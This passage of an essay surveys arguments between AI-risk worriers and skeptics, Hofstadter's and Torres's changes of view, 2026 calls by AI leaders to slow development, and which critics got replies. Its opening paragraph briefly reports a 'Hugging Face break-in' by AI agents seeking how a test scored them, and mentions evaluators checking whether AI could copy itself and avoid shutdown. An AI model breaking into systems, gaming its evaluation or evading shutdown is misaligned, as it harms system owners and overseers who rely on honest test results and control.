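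Evidence that would persuade one side often mattered little to the other. The worried group wanted to know about progress in alignment, while the skeptics wanted to see AI seek power or help create lethal technology. Both cared whether testers such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The Hugging Face break-in comes close to what the skeptics asked to see, though the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

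Twenty-two people, most of them chosen for their views, cannot represent everyone who argues about AI. But this kind of stubbornness is common. When *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars about their collaborations with opponents, about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Hofstadter and Torres

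Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind about how soon AI might surpass humans. In 2000 he organised a debate at Stanford, with Kurzweil and Moravec on the panel, on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100, and he remained doubtful. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that the language model GPT-3 was clueless. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had crossed Egypt for the second time, it had answered October 2016. About a year later he said on a podcast that he thought about AI almost every day and feared that it would soon eclipse the human race.

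Douglas Hofstadter was alarmed about AI before he changed his forecast. Melanie Mitchell, his former student, recalls that he told engineers at Google in the mid-2010s that he was terrified. He feared that simple tricks could reproduce music and thought that he considered profoundly human, and this worried him more than an evil machine did. After seeing language models, he came to believe that this might be happening.

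Torres moved in the other direction, from insider to critic, while keeping much of their forecast about AI. In 2017 they published a book on threats to human survival, and they still consider advanced AI dangerous enough to justify a moratorium. But they no longer believe that a transhumanist future is worth pursuing or that the people pursuing it deserve trust. Better evidence about AI might have produced Hofstadter's change, since he revised his forecast and kept his values, but it probably would not have changed Torres's values.

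### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and Altman agreed. Amodei also wanted independent outsiders to help evaluate AI models. A *Bloomberg* report carried by Insider.gr connects the call for a slowdown with the break-in at Hugging Face and with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said the leading companies were gambling with people's lives.

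Some of this resembles what outside critics had asked for. Leo XIV, Narayanan and Kapoor all want independent audits, Torres wants a moratorium, and McKibben wanted people to stop before building machines that surpass them. But the reasons differ. If engineers proved that a superintelligence would do exactly what its owners told it, Amodei would lose most of his reason to wait, while Torres would ask who the owners were and McKibben would still not want the machine.

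The companies also want to slow down together. According to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert thinks this could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear treaties. But Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about half, thinks companies could simply stop on their own. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports his view that they exaggerate the problem of coordination. Irving is right that nothing prevents a company from stopping alone, though it might lose its lead.

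Outside critics did not welcome the companies' change of view. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the predictions of extinction behind it. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," she told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Her objection is fair when a forecast is just a probability with no reasoning given. A forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within ten years could still have been a good one if everyone is alive in 2036. But people can test the steps that lead to such a forecast, as FRI's participants tried to do.

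Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, made the more practical objection in the same article that making a lethal virus is far harder than designing one. In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, Kohout (2026), who spent years building AI, attributes the industry's contradictions to the ideologies that pervade it, much as Gebru and Torres do.

Critics also suspected that such statements were marketing. The non-profit Palisade Research interviewed twelve current and former AI company staff, and one of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged that suspicion about herself because the company pays her. Marketing is a weaker explanation for what Coxon and Irving said, because neither was selling the companies' products when he spoke.

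### Who got an answer

Allen and Greaves, Chollet, and Gebru and Torres received detailed replies. Narayanan and Kapoor received a long rebuttal and also wrote a joint article with their opponents. Criticism has sometimes led to corrections. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute changed the wording of a report after readers objected that it presented a forecast of how panelists would vote as an ordinary probability.

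No leading singularitarian seems to have given Hui, Peacock, or Lewis and colleagues a comparable answer. Pope Leo received far more attention than any of them, but the detailed replies to him came from religious transhumanists.

Nobody has explained these silences, so any reason is an inference. Perhaps insiders answer forecasts and ignore questions of value. That fits Allen, Chollet and Hui, but not Peacock, who argued about energy, which Sandberg had discussed in detail. At least one insider had presumably read Peacock's essay, since Stuart Armstrong co-edited the book it appeared in.

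A critic's audience probably matters too. Allen was famous, Chollet was well known among AI engineers, and Gebru and Torres reached people whom effective altruists hoped to recruit. Leaving an essay by Peacock unanswered did the movement very little harm. If this is right, a critic's chance of a reply depends partly on how many of the movement's own readers have heard of the criticism, so the lack of a reply is poor evidence that an argument was weak.
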